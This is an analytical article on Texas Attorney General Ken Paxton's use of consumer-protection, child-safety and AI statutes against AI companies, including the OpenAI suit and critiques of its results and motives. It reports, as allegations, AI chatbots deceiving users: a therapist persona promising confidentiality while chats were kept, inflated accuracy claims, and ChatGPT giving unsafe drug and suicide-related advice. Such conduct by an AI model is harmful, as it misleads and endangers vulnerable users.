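# Ken Paxton's Use of Consumer Protection Law Against AI Companies: Assessments and Criticism

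## The Texas laws Paxton used and how courts have limited them

Ken Paxton, a Republican, became attorney general of Texas in 2015. The attorney general is the state's elected chief lawyer, who defends its laws in court and can sue companies in its name. Starting in 2024, Paxton used that power against companies that make or sell artificial intelligence, mostly under general laws on deception, privacy and children's safety. He ran for the US Senate in 2026 and lost on November 3. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, takes over the office and its unfinished cases in January 2027.

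Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), a law firm's chronology, covers his technology cases up to May 2026. Those that concern AI, with some additions, are these:

- June 2024: Paxton forms a team to enforce privacy law against technology and AI companies.
- September 2024: Pieces Technologies, which sells generative AI to hospitals, settles over its accuracy claims.
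- December 2024: the office investigates the chatbot company Character.AI and 14 others over minors' privacy and safety.
- February 2025: it investigates DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, over privacy and performance claims.
- August 2025: it investigates two chatbot developers over the alleged marketing of chatbots as mental health tools.
- May 2026: it investigates Meta's AI glasses, which can record audio and video.
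- October 2026: it sues OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The Deceptive Trade Practices Act

Texas passed its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) in 1973. Section 17.46(a) of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce, and most of Paxton's technology suits start from that general ban. The section then lists 34 examples, from winding back an odometer to price gouging after a disaster. Two that easily apply to AI products are claiming uses or benefits that a product lacks and hiding known facts about it to win a sale. The state can also sue over deceptive practices that aren't on the list, so Paxton's lawyers don't have to show that a chatbot case matches any of the examples.

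Texas courts consider an act deceptive if it "has the capacity to deceive an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person". King & Spalding's *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations* (2026) traces this test to the Texas Supreme Court and calls it a low threshold. Defendants can respond by citing section 17.46(c), which directs courts, in suits by the state, to take guidance where possible from federal interpretations of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The federal test considers how a claim would strike a consumer acting reasonably.

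A case often starts with a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents or testimony before any lawsuit is filed. Bracewell and Syed (2026) point out in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the attorney general's office can compel sworn written or oral answers at this stage. (Both work at Yetter Coleman, a law firm that represented Google against Texas in a suit over biometric data, and they write for companies that Texas might target next.) The office can also send demands to companies that are not the target of an investigation. Paxton sent them to Google and Apple in the DeepSeek investigation, asking for their analysis of the DeepSeek app, according to an announcement reprinted by Texas Border Business. Hudson Cook reports that he also used demands in the August 2025 inquiry to find out whether the chatbot developers had broken consumer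 protection law.

Section 17.47 lets the office sue once it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the act, or is about to, and that a suit would be "in the public interest". It must ordinarily contact the company at least seven days before suing. A company cannot get the case dismissed by changing its conduct after the state contacts it. The office can also resolve a matter without suing by accepting an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which the company promises to change its conduct, usually without admitting fault, as Pieces did.

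Texas maintains that, unlike a private plaintiff, it can sue over a deceptive practice without showing injury or reliance. A private plaintiff suing over such a practice under section 17.50 must be a "consumer", identify one of the 34 listed practices, and show that they relied on it to their detriment and that it caused economic loss or mental anguish. If the suit is groundless, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. In its petition against the gaming platform Roblox, quoted by Bracewell and Syed, the state asserts that it "is not required to allege injuries" to claim penalties. The statements it challenges include a 2009 blog post and a 2013 magazine interview. Singer, Chun and deLorimier (2025), in *AG Watch*, add that the attorney general's office has historically brought cases in which the people harmed could not have sued because they did not meet the definition of a consumer.

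The text solidly supports the state here, because neither the general ban in section 17.46(a) nor the state's power to sue in 17.47 is conditioned on reliance or damage, which section 17.50 expressly mentions. One limit that matters for AI is section 17.49(e), which excludes claims for bodily injury, death and mental anguish from the act, with narrow exceptions. So even when a petition describes a suicide, the state must allege a deception as the violation, such as a false claim that the product was safe.

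If the state wins, it can get an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and civil penalties, which go to the state. A judge may separately order compensation for identifiable victims. The cap on penalties is $10,000 per violation, half what it was before the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* took effect in 2019. If the conduct aimed to take money or property from someone aged 65 or older, the court may add up to $250,000. King & Spalding read that as $250,000 for each violation, but the words "per violation" appear in the statute only with the $10,000 figure.

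Nearly everything then depends on how one counts, and section 17.47 contains no rule for counting. Take an invented company, purely as an illustration, that published 20 false statements about the safety of its chatbot and has 100,000 account holders in Texas. Counting each false statement gives a maximum of

20 × $10,000 = $200,000.

Counting each affected account gives

100,000 × $10,000 = $1,000,000,000.

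The conduct is the same, but the second maximum penalty is 5,000 times the first. To set the actual amount, the judge or jury must weigh the gravity of the violation, any earlier violations, the amount needed for deterrence, the economic effect on the defendant, whether the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, and whatever else justice requires. Still, a company's lawyers have to plan for the larger sum. Bracewell and Syed observe that DTPA cases against technology companies tend to settle before anyone litigates the penalty, which gives courts few chances to decide how to count violations. High counts are realistic, at least in other states. Crowell & Moring report that a New Mexico jury in March 2026 ordered Meta to pay $375 million at $5,000 per violation, which works out to 75,000 violations of that state's act.

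The penalty for violating an injunction is surprisingly low by comparison. Section 17.47(e) caps it at $10,000 per violation, up to a maximum of $50,000, though the state can return to court over later violations and a judge can hold the company in contempt.

### Children's safety, privacy and the state's own AI act

The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), passed in 2023, imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have told anyone. An online service may not share, disclose or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, and it must give parents tools to manage the child's account. When it announced the Character.AI investigation, the Texas Attorney General's Office interpreted these protections as covering minors' use of AI products.

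The act also required platforms to filter "harmful" material out of what minors see, as MediaPost's *Texas Investigates Instagram, Reddit, Others Over Children's Privacy* noted. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked that requirement on First Amendment grounds in August 2024, days before it would have taken effect. In February 2025 he also blocked restrictions on targeted advertising to minors and an age-verification rule for services that carry a lot of adult material. Both orders were preliminary injunctions, and neither blocked the data-sharing or parental-tool requirements.

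TikTok challenged the act on different grounds in state court, so far without success, arguing that the law is too unclear to give fair notice of what it forbids. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Pause During Appeal in Texas Child Safety Case* (2025) reported that the Fifteenth Court of Appeals refused in December 2025 to halt the case, with its chief justice dissenting. On January 8, 2026, the same court let the claims go ahead in a two-paragraph opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Relief in Texas Child Online Security Law Dispute* (2026).

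Paxton has also used two privacy statutes. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act requires, among other things, that companies give notice and get consent before collecting and using minors' personal data. Penalties run up to $7,500 for each violation a company fails to fix after a warning. Paxton told DeepSeek that its platform violated this act. The older Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act forbids companies to capture fingerprints, voiceprints or facial geometry for commercial purposes without consent, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The 2024 facial-recognition settlement with Meta was under this act, and National Law Review describes Meta's camera glasses as an obvious next target.

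Texas also has a law written for AI, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 1, 2026. *AI is Now the Domain of State AGs* (Fishel and Gouverneur, 2025) describes a 2024 draft that would have required developers of high-risk systems to test them regularly and take measures against discrimination. The legislature dropped those duties for private companies. The enacted law instead bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, infringe constitutional rights, or produce child sexual abuse material. The state would therefore have to show that a company built or released a chatbot in order to encourage self-harm, not just that the chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. A few other bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply only to government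 bodies.

Only the attorney general can enforce TRAIGA, and before suing he must give the company written notice and 60 days to correct the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

Paxton had an early opportunity to use the act. Hoodline's *Texas Democrats Urge Paxton To Investigate Grok AI* (2026) reported that more than 40 Democratic members of the Texas House wrote to him on January 12, just as the act took effect, about Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X. Users had prompted Grok to make sexualized images, some of them depicting minors. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reported that Texas had taken no action against Musk by late October. Paxton did not use the act against OpenAI either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026),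 the petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act. The choice is easy to understand, because the DTPA has no 60-day grace period and does not require the state to prove intent.

### What defendants have won and lost

Defendants have won mostly on where and how Texas may sue, in suits over search, video apps and televisions. An AI company would face the same statute in the same courts.

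Google temporarily won the largest of these cases. Texas had sued it in Victoria County over location tracking and search history, and Google entered a special appearance, which is how an out-of-state company disputes a Texas court's power over it. On January 9, 2025, the Thirteenth Court of Appeals unanimously sided with Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google Escapes Texas Suit Over Location Tracking, Search History* (2025) explained that the alleged false statements occurred outside Texas and that the state had not shown that any of Google's 5,500 employees there made them. The same rule could help an AI developer that writes its safety pages in San Francisco.

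But Paxton asked the Supreme Court of Texas to review the judgment, the parties settled, and the court vacated it without considering the merits (*Orders Pronounced October 24, 2025*, 2025). Bracewell and Syed list the decision among the companies' successes and mention the settlement but not the vacatur. The court vacated the judgment but not the opinion, so defendants can still cite the reasoning, though it carries much less weight.

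They will also have to get past a 2025 ruling for the state by the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, which opened in September 2024 to hear most civil appeals involving the state. The court held that Texas courts have jurisdiction over the review site Yelp in a DTPA suit about what it told users about crisis pregnancy centers. TCJL, a Texas group that lobbies for limits on lawsuits, notes that the court rejected the state's argument that Yelp had consented to suit by registering to do business in Texas, because it was raised too late. An appeal in the OpenAI case would normally go to the Fifteenth Court, so its view probably matters more than the Thirteenth's.

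LG made the same kind of challenge when Texas sued it and four other television makers in December 2025, arguing that Texas had identified no misstatement specific to the state. Texas dropped the case on December 23, after the hearing but before the judge ruled, so the case set no precedent. The dismissal was without prejudice, which means Texas may file again.

Defendants have had more success challenging venue, the county where a case is heard. The DTPA allows the state to sue wherever a company "has done business", and Texas has often read this to mean any county where people can use the product. Bracewell and Syed note that the state prefers small, rural counties to big cities; Texas sued Roblox in King County, which has about 265 residents. When Texas sued TikTok in Galveston, the company argued that having users there on a generally available platform was not enough, and in March 2025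 it won a transfer to Travis County, home of the state capital. A second TikTok suit was transferred there by agreement in April. Texas filed the OpenAI case in Collin County, north of Dallas, and OpenAI could make the same argument.

Judges have also been wary of emergency orders. The DTPA lets Texas ask for a temporary restraining order without telling the company if delay would cause immediate and irreparable injury. Texas asked for these orders against three television manufacturers over the data their sets collect. Courts refused them against Samsung and TCL but granted one against Hisense, which Texas had accused of making "Chinese-sponsored surveillance devices". These orders last only days or weeks, and Texas can still pursue its claim if a court refuses one.

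TikTok's remaining argument is that its app is free, so its users are not consumers under the DTPA and the app is not a service the act covers. The act defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease", and it defines services in similar terms. If TikTok were right, the free version of ChatGPT might fall outside the act too. The state's best reply is that only private plaintiffs must be consumers, so the definition does not matter in a public suit under section 17.47. The state still has to explain how a free app counts as a service.

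No appellate court has fully answered the question. Bracewell and Syed say an appeals court rejected TikTok's petition on this point in a short unsigned order on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Law's account of a ruling by the Fifteenth Court on the same day mentions only the fair-notice challenge to the SCOPE Act. TikTok lost according to both accounts. The Texas Supreme Court had not considered the argument when Bracewell and Syed wrote in February.

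The trial court has since gone further. MLex's *TikTok faces summary judgment motion from Texas on safety claims* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Texas asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, over TikTok's statements about its "Community Guidelines" and "Restricted Mode". MLex's *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says* (2026) reported that in September Judge Cory Liu granted a partial motion and held that TikTok had violated the DTPA by misleading consumers about its efforts to protect minors from inappropriate content. This is the most useful ruling yet for Paxton's theory of AI cases, because it holds the maker of a free online product to what it said about safety.

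## The case for applying existing law to AI

The DTPA was almost 50 years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and its general ban on deceptive practices doesn't mention technology. The main attraction of Paxton's approach is that, to sue over a chatbot, the state only has to show that the product differed from what the company led people to believe. It doesn't have to define artificial intelligence, decide which models are powerful enough to cover, or wait for the legislature, which meets in regular session every other year, to pass a new law.

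Taylor, Friedman and Waltz (2026), lawyers who advise companies on state investigations, call AI "at its core, a tool" in *Compliance in the wild west*. They write that companies using it keep all their existing duties to consumers, so states "need not wait for bespoke legislation to act". They report that attorneys general see lawsuits and large settlements as the most effective way to regulate AI at this early stage. They advise companies to check accuracy claims before making them and to document safeguards against foreseeable misuse. If clients follow this advice, one settlement can change the conduct of many companies that Texas never contacts, though law firms also have a commercial reason to make the risk sound large.

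Danielle Citron, a law professor, interviewed state attorneys general and their staff for *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016). She found that they had often moved faster than federal agencies on privacy and had used broad consumer laws to fill gaps in the rules. Her study supports the general approach of using existing law this way, but it came out eight years before Paxton's first AI settlement, so it isn't evidence of how well his cases worked.

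Paxton's lawyers have made full use of the act's breadth. Bracewell and Syed warn that companies can face liability for calling a technology "safe", even if they only meant to describe their priorities. They also point to a December 2025 petition against Epic Systems, a health records company, which includes a DTPA claim but never mentions consumers. In its inquiry into Meta's AI glasses, the state compares Meta's claim that the glasses are "designed for privacy" with the company's practices. According to Crowell & Moring, Texas alleges that a subcontractor in Kenya can see users' private information.

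### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces sells software that summarizes patients' charts and drafts clinical notes for hospital staff. Its website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). A hallucination is an output that is false or misleading. The two figures are the same rate written in two ways:

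0.001% = 1 ÷ 100,000.

Such a rate depends heavily on what the company counts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the software writes 100,000 notes of 20 statements each and makes 19 severe errors in total. Counted per statement, the error rate is

19 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.00095%,

which is just under the advertised limit. Counted per note, it is

19 ÷ 100,000 = 0.019%,

which is 19 times the limit. The company can also lower the rate by narrowing its definition of "severe".

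Texas claimed the advertised rates may have been "false, misleading, or deceptive" under the DTPA. In the September 2024 settlement, an assurance of voluntary compliance, Pieces agreed to define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain the calculation. It must also tell current and future customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses and misuses of its products. Texas can demand proof of compliance indefinitely. Pieces paid no penalty and denied violating the act, and no court examined the advertised rates.

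The Pieces settlement is the best example of what existing law can do about AI. Law360 describes it as the first settlement by an attorney general under a state consumer protection act to involve generative AI. It came more than 15 months before TRAIGA took effect, and TRAIGA's bans on intentional harms would not obviously have covered an inflated accuracy claim. The remedy also fits the alleged wrong, because a hospital that knows what a figure measures can judge the product for itself. But the settlement sets no minimum accuracy, so Pieces could sell a much less accurate product as long as it described the errors honestly.

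### Chatbots that pose as therapists

In December 2024, the Texas Attorney General's Office opened Paxton's first inquiry into Character.AI, along with inquiries into how Reddit, Instagram, Discord and 11 other companies treated minors. The Character.AI inquiry relied on the SCOPE Act and the state's data privacy act and was not about deception.

Paxton turned to the deception theory in August 2025, when he sent civil investigative demands to Character.AI and to Meta over AI Studio, its tool for building custom chatbots. According to MLex's *Meta, Character.AI probed by Texas over AI-generated mental health services* (2025), the companies were suspected of misleadingly marketing chatbots as mental health tools. In the announcement, the Texas Attorney General argued that chatbots posing as emotional support can lead children to believe "they're receiving legitimate mental health care", when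 the answers are often generic and shaped by harvested personal data. Hudson Cook adds that the demands also covered whether the companies made false statements about privacy and hid important facts about data use.

Evidence for the privacy theory has since come from elsewhere. Two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that presented itself as a therapist, and it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me", according to a court notice by 39 other states and the District of Columbia. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the exchange. But the company kept users' conversations and is now trying to sell them.

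It is less clear whether the law treats that promise as the company's own. Users create Character.AI's characters and publish them for others, so the company could argue that a user invented the therapist, the software generated the sentence, and nobody at Character.AI promised anything. Texas could reply that the DTPA bans deceptive "acts or practices" as well as false advertisements, and that running a service full of fake therapists is a practice. The reply seems reasonable, but Texas hasn't yet had to defend it in court against Character.AI. Pennsylvania avoided the problem by suing the company for unlicensed medical practice, after chatbots allegedly claimed to hold state licenses.

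More than a year later, these inquiries have produced few public results. Texas sued Discord in May 2026, partly over age checks that the state says the SCOPE Act requires. Crowell & Moring's chronology, which runs to that month, still lists Character.AI only as a company under investigation and shows no suit or settlement over Meta AI Studio. The Character.AI and Meta inquiries may still be open, or the office may have dropped them without an announcement.

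Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and operational problems, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Giella writes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the assets for sale include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company scheduled an auction for December 1, if it received rival bids. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale of user data. Giella's list of those states does not include Texas, which had been investigating the company's handling of minors' data for almost two years.

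Bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from enforcing consumer law, but it limits how the state can collect a penalty. In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The states in its bankruptcy case complain that such limits are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). An early settlement like the assurance Pieces signed would at least have given Texas a written commitment to enforce.

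### The petition against OpenAI

Texas's petition against OpenAI and Altman, filed on October 23, 2026, is much more ambitious. Its DTPA count alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect users, including children. It also alleges that the company failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, presented an unreliable product as reliable, and gained users' trust with a chatbot that falsely claims human emotions. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable, an unusual step noted in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026).

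Texas blames these alleged deceptions for many harms, claiming that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted minors. The petition cites a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with Xanax. Texas took that account from his parents' lawsuit and several others from lawsuits by other people, and all of these claims remain unproven.

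Harm alone does not violate the DTPA, so Texas has to connect these harms to something misleading that OpenAI said, did or hid. A general statement that ChatGPT is safe may be too vague, because courts often treat broad praise of a product as opinion. Promises about particular safeguards, like those at issue in the TikTok case, are a stronger basis for a claim.

The petition opens oddly for a deception case, by quoting Altman's 2015 prediction that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The quote helps show that he knew AI could be dangerous, but also that he said so publicly. Texas will probably answer that a joke about the end of the world doesn't warn parents about what a chatbot may tell a teenager.

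The SCOPE Act count rests on how ChatGPT operates rather than on what OpenAI said. Texas alleges that the free version has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. It also alleges that OpenAI neither confirms who a minor's parents are nor gives parents the tools the act requires. If the act applies, these allegations should be fairly easy to prove.

It is unclear whether the SCOPE Act applies. Most of the act covers only services on which users can socialize with each other and post content for others to see. That describes Character.AI better than ChatGPT, whose users mostly talk to the software, although they can share conversations. Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, may also be an obstacle. In August 2026 Texas asked a federal appeals court to revisit a challenge to the act that involves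 this protection, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). Texas argues that the act regulates companies' own expression. That argument suits ChatGPT well, because OpenAI's software writes the answers.

Texas is asking for civil penalties and for orders that would require OpenAI to keep minors in Texas off ChatGPT, stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence, and get outside approval for new models. The ban on minors goes well beyond the SCOPE Act, which mostly leaves the decision to parents. Under the ban, a parent could not let a 16-year-old use ChatGPT for homework. Since minors have some First Amendment right to receive information, OpenAI would have a good argument against such an order.

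In the statement Smalley quoted, OpenAI said it works with experts to improve ChatGPT's safeguards and wants rules that apply to "the entire AI industry - not just one company". It did not address the individual allegations. The court appears not to have ruled in the case by early December.

### What deception law leaves out

OpenAI has an obvious interest in arguing that a suit like this is no substitute for general rules, but it is right. The DTPA does not require an AI developer to test a model, report a dangerous incident or publish a risk assessment. Safety-specific regulation can require all three from every company it covers, whatever the company has advertised. In November 2026 New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce such a law.

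Deception law can discourage openness. A company that publishes detailed safety commitments gives the state more statements to compare with its conduct, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to publish less. That would hurt outside researchers, who depend on what developers disclose.

The DTPA's ban on hiding known facts covers some failures to disclose, but a developer that never tests whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers has less to disclose than one that tests and finds that it does. The state could still sue over an unsupported safety claim, but it would have difficulty suing a company that made no such claim and ran no tests unless the law also required testing.

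The other weakness is timing. The act allows a suit when a company is "about to" break the law, but the attorney general usually learns of a misleading claim from advertising, complaints or news reports, after people have started using the product. A suit at that point may still prevent most of the harm from an inflated accuracy figure, but it would come too late to save a user who has already died or to prevent an accident during a company's internal testing, before there was any product to advertise.

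Some states are trying to apply the law that broadly. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's deceptive trade practices act after tests by the company led to a hacking incident. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also describes a letter in which several states told OpenAI to stop such tests until it can show that it can control them. It is hard to see whom the tests themselves deceived, so Alabama may need to find a misleading statement about OpenAI's security or rely on another law.

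The DTPA is still worth using. A state can punish false claims now and pass testing rules later, and evidence from the lawsuits could help legislators write better rules. The argument fails only if enforcement becomes an excuse not to legislate, and Texas legislators have already dropped testing duties for private companies once.

### Approval before release, by court order

Texas's request for an independent evaluator would bring back a form of safety regulation through the courts. The state wants the judge to bar OpenAI from releasing any new model to users in Texas until the evaluator has reviewed its safeguards and approved the release. Klibanoff and Smalley describe the evaluator as court-appointed, but the petition requires only that the court approve the evaluator, which might let OpenAI and Texas propose candidates.

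Texas would first have to win at trial or persuade the judge to impose the condition while the case is pending. OpenAI would then submit each new model to the evaluator, who could clear it or hold it back. Any dispute would presumably return to the judge, who could hold OpenAI in contempt if it released a model without approval. The order would cover only Texas, but if a model were held back, OpenAI would have to delay it everywhere or launch it without Texas, the country's second most populous state.

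The best argument for such an order is that courts may take strong measures to stop proven misconduct from recurring. If Texas proves that OpenAI repeatedly misled people about safety, there would be little reason to trust another assurance from OpenAI, and a judge has no expertise in testing models. Outside reviewers are also a familiar remedy. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 settlement with Facebook, for example, required independent privacy audits every two years. But those auditors could not block a new product, and Facebook had agreed to the audits.

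The objections are stronger, at least to the order Texas has requested. The violation under the DTPA is deception, which a court can usually cure by making the company correct its claims. An evaluator with power over every release would also control models about which OpenAI had said nothing false. The evaluator would need a clear standard. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a company to make its data security reasonable, because the order was too vague to enforce. "Approve the safety guardrails" has the same problem unless the judge specifies which tests a model must pass, and in that case a single trial court will have written the kind of testing rules that the legislature decided not to impose.

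OpenAI has a fair policy argument when it complains about being singled out. Its competitors could keep releasing models in Texas without review, including models with weaker safeguards, and users could switch to them. The argument is weaker in court, because an injunction normally binds only the company that lost.

A narrower order would avoid most of these problems. For example, the judge could bar OpenAI from claiming that a model is safe for teenagers until an independent evaluator had tested that claim. This would stay close to the deception Texas has to prove, and OpenAI could still release the model without the claim. The broader version is more likely to come from a settlement, because a company can agree to conditions that a judge would hesitate to impose.

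## The criticism that results were thin and targets political

In a little over two years, Paxton's actions against AI companies have led to no known penalty or court ruling. Only Pieces is known to have settled, and it paid nothing. The table shows what each action had produced by early December 2026.

| Company and date | Money for Texas | Change in conduct | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces, September 2024 | None | Promised to explain its accuracy claims and disclose risks | Settlement |
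| Character.AI, December 2024 and August 2025 | None known | Ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025, under pressure from many sides | Investigations announced; company now bankrupt |
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | None known | None known | Investigation announced |
| Meta (AI Studio), August 2025 | None known | Suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026, also under wider pressure | Investigation announced |
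| Meta (AI glasses), May 2026 | None known | None known | Investigation announced |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | None | None known | Lawsuit pending |

It is uncertain whether Paxton has sued Character.AI. Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026) includes it among the companies he had sued by August, while Crowell & Moring's chronology, which runs to May, lists only an investigation.

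The results in this table are thin. The promise from Pieces is useful to hospitals, but it binds only one small company. The public has learned little from the investigations beyond the accusations Paxton made when he announced them.

### The Meta and Google settlements

Paxton did far better in privacy cases. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years, and Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion. These settlements show that the office can force very large companies to pay, but they are only loosely connected to AI.

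The Meta case was about software that scanned photos on Facebook, measured the faces in them and suggested whom to tag. This was AI in a broad sense, since recognizing faces is a machine-learning task. But Texas objected to the lack of consent, and its claim would have been much the same if the software had recognized faces poorly.

Google settled claims about location tracking, its Incognito browsing mode and biometric data. Only the biometric claims, which covered face and voice recognition in products such as Google Photos and Google Assistant, had much to do with AI. Neither settlement dealt with what a chatbot tells its users, which is the main issue in the OpenAI case.

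Changes in the companies' conduct are also hard to attribute to Texas. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Texas sued about three months later. Meta's decision probably had more to do with its earlier agreement to pay $650 million to Facebook users in Illinois, which has its own biometric privacy law. Google said that it had changed the disputed policies long before it settled, and that the settlement required no new changes to its products.

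There is one good sign that the $1.4 billion Meta penalty affected later decisions. In October 2024, three months after settling, Meta announced a test of facial recognition to catch scam ads that use celebrities' faces, but it left out Texas and Illinois, evidently because it didn't want to risk a second case.

Paxton's supporters have this kind of deterrence in mind, but it may not carry over to chatbots. Companies can easily tell what the biometric law's consent rule requires, but a chatbot developer trying to comply with the DTPA has to guess which of its safety claims a Texas court would find misleading.

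### Slow cases and private negotiations

Texas can fairly reply that cases like these take years. It settled with Meta 29 months after suing and with Google more than three years after its first suit. It sued Discord 17 months after Paxton began investigating the company, alongside Character.AI and others, in December 2024. The OpenAI suit is six weeks old, which is too recent to judge by its results. The argument is weaker for Character.AI and DeepSeek, which Texas began investigating about two years ago.

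Confidentiality explains some of the silence about outcomes. Companies answer civil investigative demands in private, and the office may be negotiating with several of them. But Paxton publicly names the company and describes the suspected misconduct on the first day, then often says nothing about how the matter ended. If DeepSeek changed how it handles personal data, or if the office found nothing wrong, Texans who use the app would benefit from knowing.

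The other reply is that companies change their behavior because they fear penalties, even when Texas never collects one. Some evidence supports this. When Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, it cited questions from regulators as one reason. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters five months after Texas sent its demand about AI Studio.

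Both companies had other reasons to act. Parents had sued Character.AI over their children's deaths. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered both companies in September 2025 to explain how they protect children from harmful chatbots, and Meta was about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety. Texas probably added to the pressure, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### Elon Musk's donations and the OpenAI suit

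Paxton sued OpenAI on October 23, 2026, during early voting and 11 days before the Senate election. By then Elon Musk was paying for much of the effort to elect him. Musk cofounded OpenAI, later sued it, and now competes with ChatGPT through his chatbot, Grok.

Isenstadt (2026) reports in *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* that in late August, when Paxton had no ads on television, Musk's political adviser offered a deal to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. The two sides agreed that Musk would give $10 million to a pro-Paxton group if the group and the fund each found another $5 million.

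Musk then made much larger gifts to the fund, giving $75 million on September 9 and $83 million on September 23. The total of $158 million was nearly 58% of everything the fund raised in the third quarter. Between the two gifts, the fund launched Texas PAC to support Paxton. Hammann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas* that Musk's own group, America PAC, also worked to turn out voters and had spent almost $250,000 on Paxton by early September.

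Most of the $158 million seemingly went to a group supporting Paxton, according to Ray (2026) in *Elon Musk Pumps Over $150 Million Into Senate GOP Group*. But Isenstadt notes that Musk's money also let Republicans spend more on Senate races in Kansas and South Carolina, so the whole sum should not be counted as a gift to Paxton. Musk's gifts to the fund in September made up a third of the record $474 million that he spent on the 2026 midterms, a figure reported by Barrett (2026) in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*.

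Isenstadt attributes the donations to Republicans' fear of losing the seat and does not suggest that Musk asked for a case against OpenAI. Even without a bargain, Paxton had a serious conflict of interest because he depended on a donor who stood to gain if a court restricted OpenAI. The approval requirement Texas wants for new models would bind OpenAI but not Musk's company.

The best reply is that Paxton was suing technology companies long before he needed Musk's help. By the time he announced his Senate campaign in April 2025, he had sued Meta and Google, settled with Pieces, and opened investigations of Character.AI and DeepSeek. Matthew Ferraro, a partner at Crowell & Moring, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that attorneys general of both parties are taking action against Big Tech at a high rate, and that Texas is among the most prolific states.

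This shows that the Senate campaign doesn't explain Paxton's interest in technology, but elections may still have affected his timing. He was also on the ballot in 2022, when he sued Meta 15 days before the Republican primary and filed the biometric case against Google 19 days before the general election. A lawsuit against a large technology company is good publicity for a candidate in any race, and the OpenAI suit fits this pattern.

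In a press release quoted by Klibanoff, Paxton's office blamed the harms on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and make large fortunes despite knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous. That may be a fair description, but one could say much the same of OpenAI's main competitors, including Musk's company.

To decide whether OpenAI misled people, a court will look at what the company said about ChatGPT and how its safeguards worked, not at Paxton's motive or who paid for his ads. Judges rarely throw out a case because the official who brought it had political reasons. To win dismissal on that ground, OpenAI would have to show that Texas spared similar companies for an improper reason.

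Motive matters more for decisions that judges don't closely supervise, such as whom to investigate, which remedies to ask for and what to accept in a settlement. An attorney general who wanted to help Musk could bring a sound claim against OpenAI and then insist on terms that hurt the company more than they protect anyone.

### Texas's inaction on Grok

The better evidence of favoritism is Paxton's treatment of Grok. Klibanoff reported that nine months after Democratic legislators asked him to investigate Grok's sexualized images, Texas had taken no action against Musk, though California had opened an investigation. No Texas action appears to have become public since. Nathan Johnson, then running to replace Paxton, had already complained to Axios in August that Paxton "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk".

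Paxton could offer two defenses. TRAIGA requires proof of intent, which would be hard to establish when users wrote the prompts. His office might also have sent Musk's company a confidential demand that nobody has reported.

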